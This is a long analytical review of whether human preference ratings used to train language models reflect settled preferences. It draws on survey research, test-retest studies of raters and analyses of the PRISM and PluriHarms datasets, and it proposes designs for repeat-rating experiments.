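If raters disagree because their preferences differ, a majority label discards information that a developer needs. A comparison that splits raters 80 to 20 gets the same label as one on which everyone agrees. A language model trained on such labels learns to give the answer the majority prefers, so if the same 20% of people are outvoted each time, it never learns to give the answers they prefer.

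Training on every vote instead of the majority label only partly solves this, because the gap between two answers' scores in the Bradley-Terry model does not show whether raters have different tastes or are each unsure. Zhang and colleagues found that reward models favored one answer about as strongly when raters were divided as when they agreed, even after training on all the individual ratings. They propose predicting a range of scores for each answer, so that the model can represent how much people differ.

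Other researchers make the same argument about human labels in general. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) uses the term "human label variation" for any plausible variation in people's labels. It avoids "disagreement" because that word implies that two different judgments can't both be right. It assumes that people usually give their best judgment, and that labels vary because an item is ambiguous, the person is unsure, people really disagree, or several labels are correct.

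This list covers more than differences in taste, because a person who is unsure may choose differently next time. Zhang and colleagues also could not tell firm tastes from indecision, because they inferred the causes of disagreement from the answers, without asking the raters for their reasons or having them choose again.

### No settled preference

The idea that people answer questions without having a preference comes largely from political surveys. In 1964 the political scientist Converse, in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, compared the same Americans' answers in interviews about two years apart. On a typical policy question, about 13 people in 20 took the same side both times, compared with the 10 in 20 expected by chance. Converse argued that people with real beliefs, even unusual ones, would repeat their answers, so the changes were evidence that many respondents had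 no real belief.

A third interview strengthened the argument, because people's first answers predicted their third answers as well as their second answers did. If opinions had changed gradually, the more recent answers should have been better predictors. Converse proposed that some people had fixed opinions and the rest answered at random. This model almost perfectly fit the answers to a question about whether government or private business should provide housing and electricity. If 30% of people never change their answer and the other 70% flip a coin, 65% will repeat their answer.

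Bad questions might explain the inconsistent answers. Converse replied that people who had brought up a topic on their own gave much more stable answers to the same questions about it, so the questions worked for people who had opinions. But Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, reanalyzed the data and attributed nearly all the inconsistency to vague questions and answer categories. He found that the effect varied only slightly between kinds of people.

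The repeat rate alone can't settle this dispute. Suppose everyone has a fixed opinion, but each recorded choice has a 23% chance of differing from the person's usual choice. This chance is the flip rate. Two answers from the same person would then match with probability 0.77² + 0.23², or about 65%, as in Converse's model. The first answer would also predict the third as well as the second answer would.

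Gambling experiments provide a different kind of evidence. *The Construction of Preference*, by the psychologist Slovic, describes a study in a Las Vegas casino that offered people two bets. One gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The other gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both bets are worth nine chips on average, and people chose them about equally often. But when people named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, 87% of those who had chosen the safer bet put a higher price on the riskier one.

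Slovic attributes these reversals to people focusing on the amounts of money when they name a price and on the odds when they choose. In a later experiment, replacing money with prizes such as movie passes reduced the reversals from 41% to 24%. Economists tried to eliminate them with larger payments and clearer instructions but mostly failed. The reversals disappeared only in markets where people made repeated decisions, got feedback and were heavily penalized for inconsistency. Slovic concludes that people often construct a preference as they answer, so how they are asked helps determine the result.

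A rater might likewise choose A over B but give B the higher score when judging each answer alone. The bets had the same average payoff, though, so reversals between them do not show that people lack preferences when one option is plainly better. Constructed preferences may also not last. Simon (2008) found that preferences that shifted while people made a decision returned to their earlier level within a week in one experiment and within 15 minutes in another, which suggests that people had fairly stable underlying preferences.

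Zaller and Feldman (1992) argue in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* that people hold conflicting considerations and answer using the ones that come to mind. They reject both Converse's account of random answers and Achen's account of fixed opinions. They describe a man who could not decide whether government should guarantee incomes, because he wanted equality but resented people who refused to work.

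On this theory, a question can change people's answers by bringing a consideration to mind. In one Cold War survey, 37% of Americans said they would allow communist reporters into the United States, compared with 73% of those who had first been asked whether Russia should admit American reporters. Similarly, a rater judging two answers about a necklace may value both guidance and brevity, and choose based on whichever quality comes to mind first.

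### Four kinds of response

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply this research to RLHF. They argue that developers should check whether ratings reflect preferences before deciding how to combine them. They expect people to have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better, but are more concerned about judgments of harm, political neutrality or emotional support, where raters may never have considered the question. They sort responses into four kinds.

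| Kind of response | Where the rating comes from | How to recognize it | What to do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater has no preference but has to answer | Ratings vary widely over time on content that gives no basis for a preference | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | The rater forms a judgment from whatever stands out | Ratings change with wording or context | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
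| Measurement artifact | The task or interface fails, or the rater misunderstands it | Ratings suggest confusion about the task | Fix the task or screen raters |
| Genuine preference | The rater has a real taste or value, though perhaps a weak one | Ratings persist over time and across wordings, fit related views and predict behavior | Train on it, and preserve differences between people |

For example, Ghafouri and colleagues treat widely varying scores for a routine greeting as non-attitudes, because a greeting gives the rater little to evaluate. They treat varying scores for a neutral reply to "Is Kanye a good role model?" as constructed preferences, because the rater could reasonably see the reply as either balanced or evasive.

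The scores vary in both examples, and the researchers use the content to decide which kind of response they are seeing. The scheme therefore can't provide independent evidence that bland content produces non-attitudes. It also can't distinguish carelessness from having no opinion, because someone who rates a greeting carelessly would produce the same pattern of scores as someone with no opinion about it.

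Consistency checks also miss raters who interpret the instructions differently. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical, and each may rate the same answer the same way every time. Ghafouri and colleagues see this as a fault in the question, which clearer instructions should fix. A researcher who emphasizes real differences could reply that people read "helpful" differently because they want different kinds of help. If so, a stricter definition would increase agreement by preventing raters from expressing what they want.

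### Objections to the four-way classification

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the four kinds of response need different treatment. A developer should discard a rating that contains no information, but rewrite a question that confuses people. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a statistical model could estimate, without this classification, how error-prone and how lenient each rater is and how hard each comparison is to judge. But a high estimated error rate does not show whether to discard the rating or rewrite the question.

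They also point out that the less consistent raters in their data judged prompts to be less harmful on average, so the errors do not cancel out. This reply is weaker because a model that estimates each rater's leniency could correct for at least part of the difference. In either case, researchers need people to rate the same items more than once.

Another objection is that the inconsistent raters were not paying attention. Ghafouri and colleagues answer that inconsistency persists among raters who pass attention checks and rate unambiguous items consistently, and that it varies with the wording and type of content. This rules out people who click at random throughout the task, but raters' attention could still lapse on the items that seem least important, such as greetings.

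The checks would also cost money, so Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating only a small part of a dataset. A project with 10,000 comparisons could repeat 500 of them, adding about 5% to its rating costs. If raters made the same choice 75% of the time, the margin of error would be roughly four percentage points. That would be precise enough to show whether choices across the dataset were fairly stable or nearly random, though not for each rater or comparison. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether filtering or reweighting ratings in this way produces a better reward model.

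### Different explanations for different comparisons

The three explanations are alternatives for any one vote, but all of them can hold within one dataset, even among one person's votes. If one answer gets a calculation right and the other gets it wrong, a vote for the wrong one is probably a mistake. Opposite votes on the necklace answers may reflect firm tastes. If two greetings are nearly identical, most raters may have no preference and choose arbitrarily.

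According to Ghafouri and colleagues, it is reasonable to treat disagreement as random error when raters understand the criterion in the same way, their views are stable, and the rating task captures those views without distorting them. Comparisons between answers that clearly differ in quality probably meet these conditions, but comparisons on contested political questions often will not.

Researchers can also mistake errors for differences in perspective. *VariErr NLI* (2024) studied a task in which people decide whether one sentence supports, contradicts or leaves open another. Four annotators labeled 500 items and wrote 1,933 explanations, one for each label. They then checked their own explanations and one another's. Some disagreement remained, but some apparent alternative readings turned out to be errors. The annotators did not always recognize their own mistakes. Of the 153 "neutral"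 labels rejected as errors, 92 were caught only by other annotators. A person can therefore repeat the same wrong answer and appear to have a stable preference.

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* presents a statistical method for separating some of these sources. The method estimates how hard each item is, how strict each annotator is, and how much particular pairs of annotators agree beyond what difficulty and strictness explain. More of this extra agreement makes it less plausible that all annotators are aiming at one true label. The method can show that annotators have different standards, but someone still has to decide whether each standard is acceptable.

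### What each explanation predicts

The explanations make different predictions about what happens when the same people choose again, when the wording changes and when more people vote.

| | Error in measuring a shared quality | Real differences between people | No settled preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-retest agreement | About as low as inter-rater agreement, if raters make similar numbers of errors | Close to 100% | Low, and about 50% if raters choose at random |
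| Inter-rater agreement | Rises with training, care and clearer instructions | Stays low on divisive comparisons, but is higher among people with similar tastes | Low, unless something in the presentation influences everyone in the same way |
| Changes in wording or order that keep the meaning | Little effect on which answer wins | Little effect | Change people's choices, often in the same direction |
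| Adding raters | The majority settles on the better answer | The split settles on the population's division of tastes, and depends on who takes part | The split settles too, but depends on how the question is asked |

The last row shows why a stable vote count is not enough to identify the right explanation. If the votes settle at 80% for A, A may be better, 80% of people may prefer it, or the question's wording may lead people to choose it 80% of the time. Recruiting different people would help test the second explanation, and rewording the question would help test the third.

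Comparing the first two rows directly tests for real differences. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025) propose a grid in *Consistency is Key* that combines agreement with others and agreement with oneself. If both are high, the task is straightforward. If people repeat their own choices but differ from one another, they probably have different perspectives. If both are low, the item is ambiguous or difficult, or the raters were careless. Abercrombie and colleagues expect few cases in which people agree with one another but not with themselves.

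For two-way choices, the size of the gap has an exact meaning. Suppose each rater has a fixed probability p of choosing A, and makes each choice independently. The rater will repeat a choice with probability p² + (1 − p)². Two different raters match with the same formula, using the average of p across all raters. Subtracting one from the other gives

test-retest agreement − inter-rater agreement = 2 × (variance of p across raters)

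If every rater has the same 80% chance of choosing A, the variance between raters is zero, and so is the gap between self-agreement and agreement with others. If 80% of raters always choose A and the rest always choose B, the variance is 0.16 and the gap is 32 points. The gap does not distinguish error from the lack of a settled preference, since both can make the same person change their choice. Changing the wording is a better way to tell them apart. Memory can also widen the gap, because raters who remember their first choice may repeat it even if they had no real preference.

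Abercrombie and colleagues tried to validate their grid on four text-labeling tasks, such as identifying offensive language. Two researchers read the items and marked each as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. They often disagreed, with kappas from 0.02 to 0.47, and their final labels did not predict either kind of agreement. The study had only 16 annotators and 50 items per task, so it does not refute the grid, but it suggests that even trained readers have trouble telling from an item alone why people disagree about it.

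## How often people repeat their own choice

Researchers rarely ask raters to choose between the same language model answers twice. Two recent studies did. In one, academics comparing answers about research literature made the same choice 94% of the time. In the other, chatbot users comparing answers to their own questions did so only 68% of the time.

### Academics judging answers about research

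*SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a site where researchers ask language models questions about the scientific literature, such as what makes large RNA molecules hard to characterize for use in medicine. The site finds relevant papers and gives them to two randomly chosen models, which each write a long answer with citations. It then removes formatting such as bullet points and bold text, and the user votes for one answer, a tie or "both bad".

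The original voters were 102 academics, each with at least two peer-reviewed publications and an hour of training. To check their votes, Zhao and colleagues picked 100 questions at random from each of four fields. For each question, the original voter judged the same two answers again at least two weeks later, and a second expert with a similar research background judged them independently.

| Field | Same person twice: agreement | Same person twice: weighted kappa | Two experts: agreement | Two experts: weighted kappa |
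|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural science | 94% | 0.91 | 82% | 0.76 |
| Healthcare | 91% | 0.89 | 87% | 0.82 |
| Humanities and social sciences | 96% | 0.94 | 78% | 0.70 |
| Engineering | 93% | 0.91 | 82% | 0.75 |
| Average | 94% | 0.91 | 82% | 0.76 |

These figures are high even after allowing for chance. Across all the site's votes, 44% went to answer A, 45% to answer B and 11% to one of the two kinds of tie, so two unrelated votes would match about 40% of the time. With 400 comparisons, the margin of error is about two percentage points for the 94% and four for the 82%, so the gap between them is too large to be chance.

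The differences between fields are less certain because each field had only 100 comparisons. Academics in the humanities and social sciences repeated their own choices most often and agreed with a colleague least often, while those in healthcare did the opposite. This might be because the humanities leave more room for differing standards, but a new sample could easily change the order of the fields.

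Zhao and colleagues conclude that the academics' choices did not depend on a momentary bias. But a lasting bias would also lead people to repeat their choices, and the site's voters did favor longer answers, though less strongly than voters on Chatbot Arena.

### Chatbot users judging answers to their own questions

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tests whether people prefer answers from a chatbot that uses stored information about them. The researchers recruited paid participants online and asked them to run a prompt in their own ChatGPT accounts. The prompt produced a profile of the participant and a list of 100 recent questions. A model then answered each question twice, once with nine relevant entries from the profile and once without them.

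For each participant, another language model picked the 15 questions where the stored information had changed the answer most. Participants said which of two answers they would rather receive, on a five-point scale from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better". Ten of them came back three days later and judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

| First choice | Chose the same answer again | Rate | Approximate 95% interval |
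|---|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% | 60–84% |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% | 41–75% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% | 57–78% |

A change from "much better" to "slightly better" counted as a match if the participant preferred the same answer. Even by this fairly lenient standard, participants failed to repeat about a quarter of their strong preferences. They repeated their slight preferences less often, and the interval for that rate includes the 50% expected from random choice. The 15-point difference between strong and slight preferences is plausible, but a sample this small could produce it by chance. The researchers nevertheless used only the strong preferences to test their reward model.

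The intervals in the table are also too narrow. They treat the 75 choices as independent, but the choices came from only ten people. If two of the ten hurried through the second session, about 15 of the 75 choices would suffer together. Statisticians adjust for this by multiplying the variance by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of choices per person and ρ measures how much more alike one person's results are than results from different people. Here m averages 7.5. A ρ of 0.1 would widen the overall interval to about 54–82%, and a ρ of 0.3 would widen it to about 50–86%. The true rate of self-agreement among such users could therefore be little better than chance or not far below that of the academics.

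There is no matching figure for agreement between people, because each participant judged answers to private questions that drew on personal information.

### Why the two results differ

Chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because even the widest of these intervals reaches only 86%, while the academics' rate is probably at least 92%. But the studies differed in too many ways to identify a single cause.

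Memory probably made the gap smaller, because the chatbot users chose again after three days and the academics after two weeks, and people are more likely to remember a choice after a shorter time. Academics might have remembered a striking mistake in an answer, but they could also have found it again by applying the same knowledge.

The way ties were counted may have lowered the users' figure. All 75 of their first choices favored one answer, and a later "about the same" counted as a change. Users called ties in 18% of the study's main judgments, so some of the 24 changes were probably ties. If ten were ties, users picked the opposite answer only 14 times, and their agreement without ties would be 51 out of 65, or 78%. The academics could also lose a match by switching to a tie, but they called ties less often, and repeating a tie counted as a match.

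The comparisons may also have been harder for the chatbot users. SciArena paired models of widely differing strength. On the usual scale for such ratings, its top model would beat its lowest-ranked one about 86% of the time, although many pairs were much closer. Three of the SciArena researchers reviewed 133 votes from the public and considered 98 clearly reasonable, 23 defensible but open to argument and 12 wrong. Counting the clearly reasonable and wrong votes together, they saw a clear winner in about five in six comparisons, though knowing how the user had voted may have influenced them.

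In the memory study, the same model wrote both answers. The researchers chose pairs whose content differed greatly, but the differences did not consistently favor either answer. When the model received ordinary instructions about using the profile, participants preferred the personalized answer 39% of the time and the other one 42%. A participant might find a reference to their job or hobbies thoughtful in one session and intrusive in the next. They might also have lost interest in the original question by the second session.

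Training and expertise could matter too. An academic who checks whether a cited paper supports a claim has a standard that will still apply two weeks later, while the chatbot users only had to say which answer they would prefer to receive. Machine translation research gives this explanation some support. Translation students who repeated a set of judgments from a 2013 contest were more consistent than the contest's own judges and called fewer ties. But expertise can't be separated from the other differences between the academics and the chatbot users, because no one gave both groups the same comparisons.

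As with Converse's surveys, the repeat rate alone does not show how the instability was distributed across comparisons. People would repeat 68% of their choices if they had a 20% chance of going against their usual preference each time they judged a comparison, or if they had firm preferences on 36% of comparisons and chose at random on the rest. The academics' 94% would result from about a 3% chance on every comparison, or from random choices on 12% of them.

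### Repeated labels and similarity ratings

Abercrombie and colleagues, whose grid combines agreement with others and with oneself, ran a repeat test on related tasks. They asked crowdworkers to label the same 200 short texts twice, two weeks apart. Thirty people started and 16 finished. The texts were divided equally among four tasks: spotting offensive language, judging whether a text is positive, negative or objective, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and deciding whether a word refers to something.

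| Task | Same person twice | Two different people |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 74.4% | 68.3% |
| Sentiment | 69.2% | 63.6% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 72.6% | 58.6% |
| Whether a word refers to something | 80.5% | 76.2% |
| Overall | 74.2% | 66.7% |

When asked again, people gave a different label about a quarter of the time. All 16 people were between 67.5% and 81.5% consistent, so the result is not due to a few careless individuals. The spread between people implies a margin of error of about two points for the overall figure. An earlier study of hate speech, by some of the same researchers and using the same recruitment site, found nearly identical consistency, at 74.5%.

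These rates probably underestimate how consistent people are on ordinary texts, because Abercrombie and colleagues deliberately chose texts on which earlier annotators had disagreed. After correction for chance, people agreed little with their own earlier answers (an average kappa of 0.23) and even less with each other (0.04). The tasks also differ from choosing between two chatbot answers, because most of the tasks have an intended answer.

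Contrary to their expectations, Abercrombie and colleagues did not find that people were more consistent on social tasks, such as judging offensiveness, than on linguistic ones. Agreement, both with oneself and between people, was highest on the apparently technical task of deciding what a word refers to. Only 14.5% of the texts had high self-agreement but low agreement between people, the pattern that firm but differing views would produce. Both were low on 36.5% of the texts. With only 16 people per text, many texts could have been misclassified by chance, but the result suggests that unstable labels were common among the disputed texts.

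The researchers also searched the main archive of language-processing papers in September 2022. Among more than 80,000 papers, they found 56 that reported how often annotators agreed with themselves. That is very few, even though many of the 80,000 did not involve human labels and had no reason to report this. More than half of the 56 concerned machine translation.

Even these 56 papers provide only weak evidence of how stable judgments are over time. Fifteen gave too little information to work out how long people waited before labeling an item again. Most of the others repeated items within one session, so people may have remembered their earlier answers. Two papers compared different intervals, one from minutes to days and the other from a week to a month, and both found that consistency fell as the interval grew.

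In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), eight people scored how similar pairs of language model answers were, from 1 to 5. Each person rated three pairs again in the same session, with the order reversed and at least 12 other items in between. They gave the same score in 16 of 24 cases for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning. No score moved by more than one point, whereas two different people's scores were within one point of each other only 78% to 84% of the time.

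The participants were judging similarity and were told to ignore which answer was better. Similarity does not depend on which answer comes first, so reversing the order is a milder test than it would be for a preference. Giving the same score out of five twice is harder than picking the same side twice, so the 67% exact match rate for overall similarity is not directly comparable to the chatbot users' 68%. With 24 repeats, the true rate could be anywhere from about 47% to 82%.

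Accidental or partial repeats can also provide some evidence. For example, *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) compares pairs of scores from the same person in PRISM, a collection of conversations between people and language models. However, these are scores for single answers, not choices between two.

### Repeat tests of translations and films

Machine translation researchers checked self-agreement long before chatbots became popular. At WMT, a yearly translation contest, judges ranked the output of competing systems and saw some of the same translations more than once. In the 2013 contest, kappa was at most 0.65 for a judge's repeated rankings and 0.40 for two different judges. Depending on how often judges declared ties, these values correspond to about 77–83% agreement with oneself and 60–70% agreement with others. Graham, Baldwin and colleagues (2012) had already complained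 that judges shown the same pair of translations twice reached "only low levels of agreement".

Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, came closest to testing the kind of ratings used in RLHF. They wanted to train a translation model on human judgments, so they first measured how reliable those judgments were. Fourteen students fluent in German and English compared 400 pairs of translated sentences from TED talks, choosing one translation or "no preference". They saw 100 of the pairs twice, in different sections of the task. Another 16 students scored the same translations one at a time, from 1 to 5.

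For direct choices, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.51 for students' agreement with themselves and 0.24 for their agreement with one another. If the students had always picked a side, and picked each side equally often, these values would mean that they agreed with themselves about 75% of the time and with one another about 62% of the time. For single scores, alpha was 0.40 within students and 0.23 between them. The difference in self-agreement between direct choices and single scores could easily be due to chance.

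Kreutzer and colleagues chose translations that were similar in length but differed in measured quality, so the students were not judging nearly identical sentences. The students found the pairwise task hard when both translations were bad in similar ways, and the scoring task hard when they had to weigh different types of errors.

The students varied much more than Abercrombie and colleagues' crowdworkers. Alpha for direct choices averaged 0.51 across students, with a standard deviation of 0.21. If chatbot users vary as much, ten people are too few to give a reliable average.

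Researchers could also use this variation to select raters who are more consistent with themselves. When Kreutzer and colleagues kept only the five most self-consistent students, alpha between students rose from 0.24 to 0.39 for direct choices. Keeping the eight most self-consistent students in the scoring task raised it from 0.28 to 0.51, after adjustment for how harshly each student scored. Some of the disagreement between students therefore came from those who were less consistent with themselves. The improvement might be smaller with new raters, because the researchers chose the cutoffs after seeing the results.

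*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) develops a similar idea mathematically. A company could repeat some comparisons and base an annotator's pay partly on how often the choices match. According to its analysis, this often reveals more about the annotator's effort than checking against an expert, especially when people are evenly divided, because a careful annotator could then easily disagree with the expert. However, the paper assumes that a committed annotator will be highly consistent over time. If careful people change a quarter of their strong preferences in three days, as the chatbot users did, inconsistency is much weaker evidence of carelessness. Paying for consistency could also reward people who follow a simple rule, such as always choosing the longer answer.

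Recommender systems, which predict what films or products someone will like, also rely on ratings that people don't always repeat. Amatriain, Pujol and Oliver (2009) studied the noise in users' ratings in *I Like It... I Like It Not*. Later researchers built on this work by having people rate the same items repeatedly. In *The Magic Barrier Revisited*, Jasberg and Sizov (2017) asked people to rate film trailers several times. They found that 35% of people gave the same rating every time, about 50% used two different ratings, and 15% used three or more.

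The 35% is not comparable with a test-retest rate, because someone who rates a trailer several times has more chances to change the rating, and a one-point change on a scale is less serious than reversing a choice. Even so, when Jasberg and Sizov used the ratings to compare three recommender systems, the changes were enough to produce three different rankings, depending on which round of ratings they used.

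Toledo, Gretz and colleagues (2019), in *Automatic Argument Quality Assessment*, repeated a test on a whole crowd. They asked people which of two short arguments most people would prefer, and collected about 16 usable judgments per pair. A few months later, they collected new judgments on 500 of the pairs. The share of people choosing each argument correlated at 0.81 between the two rounds, although kappa between individuals was only 0.42. This tests whether the crowd's division of opinion can be reproduced, but not whether any one person would choose the same argument again.

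### Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings

No well-known published study tests whether people repeat their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of chatbot answers. Users press these buttons in the middle of a conversation, often because an answer was unusually helpful or annoying, and rarely have a reason to rate the same answer again. A company could show users their old conversations and ask for new ratings, but by then they would know whether the advice had worked, so a changed rating could reflect that knowledge instead of inconsistency.

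Before the study with students, Kreutzer and other colleagues tried to train a translation model on 148,000 ratings, on a five-star scale, that users of a shopping site had given to about 70,000 translated product titles. The results were disappointing, and the researchers suspected that the ratings were unreliable. They did not ask the same users to rate the titles again, so the ratings may have failed for another reason, such as users rating the product instead of the translation.

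### A repeat test that could settle the question

A better repeat test would have many people each repeat a modest number of comparisons. Suppose 200 raters each repeat 20 comparisons, giving 4,000 repeated choices. If they make the same choice both times in about 75% of cases and ρ is 0.1, the margin of error would be about 2.3 percentage points. Ten raters repeating 400 comparisons each would also produce 4,000 choices, but the margin would be almost nine points.

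The comparisons should be a random sample of those that developers use. With 2,000 comparisons, two raters could judge each one, and researchers could measure how often raters agree with themselves and with each other on the same answers. Some raters should judge answers to their own prompts and others answers to other people's prompts, to show whether the difference between academics and chatbot users comes partly from personal questions.

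Raters should not know which comparisons are repeats, so in the second session the researchers could mix the 20 old comparisons with 20 new ones. They could also swap the positions of the two answers in half of the old comparisons, to detect any habit of favoring one side of the screen.

The interval between ratings should vary too. Researchers could assign raters at random to return after one day, two weeks or two months. If raters repeated their choices less often after two weeks than after one day, but about as often after two months as after two weeks, that would suggest that people were remembering their first choices at the shortest interval. A continuing decline would be harder to interpret, because people's needs and tastes can change in two months. Raters should be able to call a tie both times, and the researchers should report changes to a tie separately from changes to the opposite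 answer.

A smaller group of raters would need to judge some comparisons many times to distinguish occasional mistakes from the absence of a preference. A 68% repeat rate could mean that raters have a preference on every comparison but choose against it 20% of the time, or that they have firm preferences on 36% of comparisons and choose randomly on the rest. Three judgments per comparison would not separate these explanations, because all three would match 52% of the time under either one. With six judgments, all six would match on 26% of comparisons under the first explanation and 38% under the second. The judgments would need to be far enough apart that raters did not remember their earlier answers.

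Many developers could afford the main part of this test. Each of the 200 raters would make 20 choices in the first session and 40 in the second, or 12,000 in total. If each comparison took three minutes, as in Lyu and colleagues' study, this would take 600 hours and cost $15,000 at $25 an hour. Wang and colleagues spent almost nine times as much on recruiting and training raters for *Social Arena*.

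## Whether a rating survives a change in wording, order or context

A repeat test shows how often people change their choices, but not why. To find out why, researchers can keep the content the same and change something that should not affect a settled preference, such as the wording of a request, the order of two answers or what else is on the screen.

### Different scores for the same answer

Ghafouri and colleagues, who doubt that many ratings express a settled preference, looked for evidence in two existing datasets. One was PRISM, described in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024). Its participants wrote their own prompts and scored answers from up to four models by moving a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The interface recorded a score from 1 to 100 but didn't show it to them. The highest-scoring model then continued the conversation, giving two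 answers at each later turn for the participant to score.

Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 pairs of nearly identical exchanges in which the same person had scored both exchanges. In 136 of these pairs (20%), the scores differed by at least 15 points. The two answers were identical in only 65 of the 136, so in the other 71 the participant might have liked one answer better.

Counting only cases where the same model gave the same answer left 44 pairs of scores, which differed by 35 points on average. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. Other pairs include 89 and 15 for an accurate explanation of whether you can bury a geocache (a container hidden for treasure hunters), and 47 and 1 for an answer that only repeated the prompt. Ghafouri and colleagues attributed 25 of the 44 pairs to having no preference, 14 to preferences formed on the spot,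 4 to problems with the task and 1 to a genuine but unsettled view.

Ghafouri and colleagues chose the 44 pairs because the scores differed, so the pairs illustrate inconsistency but don't show how common it is, as the researchers acknowledge. If participants scored 100 identical pairs, 44 would be an alarming share, but if they scored 1,000, it would be about 4%. The greeting probably accounts for three of the 44, since three scores make three pairs.

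Many of the scores may have been given side by side rather than on separate occasions. The opening screen showed answers from different models, but at later turns both answers came from the same model, which could easily produce the same short reply twice. One participant wrote "You can clearly see he is confused and befuddled" and scored two identical replies at 91 and 50. Few people would type that sentence in two conversations, so the replies probably appeared together. Four of the nine examples that Ghafouri and colleagues publish include a score of exactly 50. If the slider started in the middle, some participants may have scored one copy and left the other untouched.

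The greeting is different because a later turn shows only two answers, so the three scores for the same model's reply must have come from at least two screens. The other answers on those screens may have differed, and a better one could make an ordinary greeting look worse, but this is unlikely to explain a jump from 10 to 100. In *Contrastive ESA* (2026), people scored several translations on one screen, and a stronger translation lowered the scores of the others by only about half a point on average, when typical scores were around 80. Individual scores may have moved more than that.

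Kirk and colleagues also looked at how people scored duplicated answers. Partly because of the results, they recommend treating scores within 5 to 10 points of each other as ties. This suggests that gaps of 35 points were not typical.

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the typical PRISM participant gave conflicting scores to more than half of similar pairs. This figure probably measures how often participants preferred one model's answer to another's, rather than how often they contradicted themselves. The paper's appendix counts 43,933 similar pairs, and the two scores differ by at least 15 points in 55% of them. PRISM contains 42,306 pairs of rival answers to the same opening prompt, so most of the similar pairs are probably two models' answers to one prompt. Participants were supposed to score those answers differently if one was better.

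### The same request in different words

In the other dataset, people scored requests instead of answers. For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people in the United States how harmful 150 requests to a chatbot were, from 0 (a question about the weather) to 100 (a question about how to traffic children). Nobody scored the same request twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues used software to find similar ones. They found seven pairs and judged three to be the same request in different words.

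| Topic | First wording | Second wording | Average scores | People whose scores differed by more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | Which degrees its senior executives commonly hold | Where its chief executive studied, and what | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5% |
| Software security | How a researcher would look for weaknesses in an app without exploiting them | Detailed steps for finding weaknesses, for someone studying the subject | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22% |
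| Nuclear reactor | How to override safety controls and ignore alarms | How to maximize power while suppressing automatic shutdown | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24% |

Across the three topics, 47 of 281 pairs of scores (16.7%) differed by more than 30 points. One person scored one of the two reactor requests 100 and the other 0.

The requests may not be equivalent, though. Li and colleagues had a language model write 11 versions of each request, from harmless to clearly harmful, and kept at most two. Two very similar requests may therefore have been written to differ in harm. The second reactor request mentions maximizing power, which could sound like a legitimate engineering goal. The first security request rules out exploiting any weaknesses. Ghafouri and colleagues did not always treat such assurances as mere wording. In another pair, about self-injury, they expected lower harm scores for the version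 whose writer wanted to avoid the risks.

Even if the requests are equivalent, the 16.7% should be compared with how often people change their scores when they rate the same request twice. If people who scored an identical reactor request twice also moved by more than 30 points about a quarter of the time, the wording would explain little. However, the second reactor wording scored 15 points lower on average, so the wording did push people in a common direction. For the security requests, the averages barely differed even though 22% of people gave the two versions very different scores. Some must have moved up and others down, as they might if they were careless, unsure or focused on different details.

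The participants may well have hurried. The median participant took 65 minutes to answer 60 questions about themselves and score all 150 requests, which leaves at most 26 seconds per request. Some scores look like slips. One person gave 100 to a request for a story about children tormenting a cat but 6 to a more graphic version. In the four pairs where Ghafouri and colleagues considered one request worse, 8% of people scored the milder one more than 15 points higher.

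Wording can also affect people's choices when they know exactly what their goal is. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) taught people the rules of a simple delivery game, in which a vehicle loses a point for each move and gains a point for each coin and 50 for reaching its destination. People then compared pairs of short paths. Sometimes one path had earned more points so far, but the other showed better decisions about where to go next.

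In one experiment, researchers changed only the question, replacing "Which path do you prefer?" with versions that encouraged people to judge either the points earned or the quality of the decisions. This shifted choices significantly in some settings but not in others. The original question did not specify which of the two to judge. People may still have had a view about what was valuable, since they had all learned the same goal. Similarly, a rater asked which answer is "better" may have firm tastes but be unsure which of them the question is about.

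### Whether inconsistent raters are biased

Ghafouri and colleagues also split the PluriHarms raters into two halves by consistency. The more consistent half scored requests 13.2 points higher on average. The researchers take this gap as evidence that inconsistent raters are more lenient and that the errors do not cancel out.

This conclusion depends on how they measured consistency. They grouped requests into themes, such as child harm or privacy, and calculated how much each person's scores varied within a theme. They then divided that variation by how much the same person's scores varied across random groups of requests. A low ratio counts as consistent, and a ratio near 1 as no better than random.

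The measure can penalize raters for distinguishing between requests. Suppose a theme contains five requests about self-harm, ranging from a worried parent's question to a plainly dangerous one. A careful rater might score them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 and get a ratio near 1. Another rater might give all five 90 and get a ratio of 0, which counts as perfectly consistent. Li and colleagues deliberately included requests at many levels of harm, so a good rater's scores should vary within a theme. Strict raters may also look more consistent because scores near the top of the scale have little room to vary.

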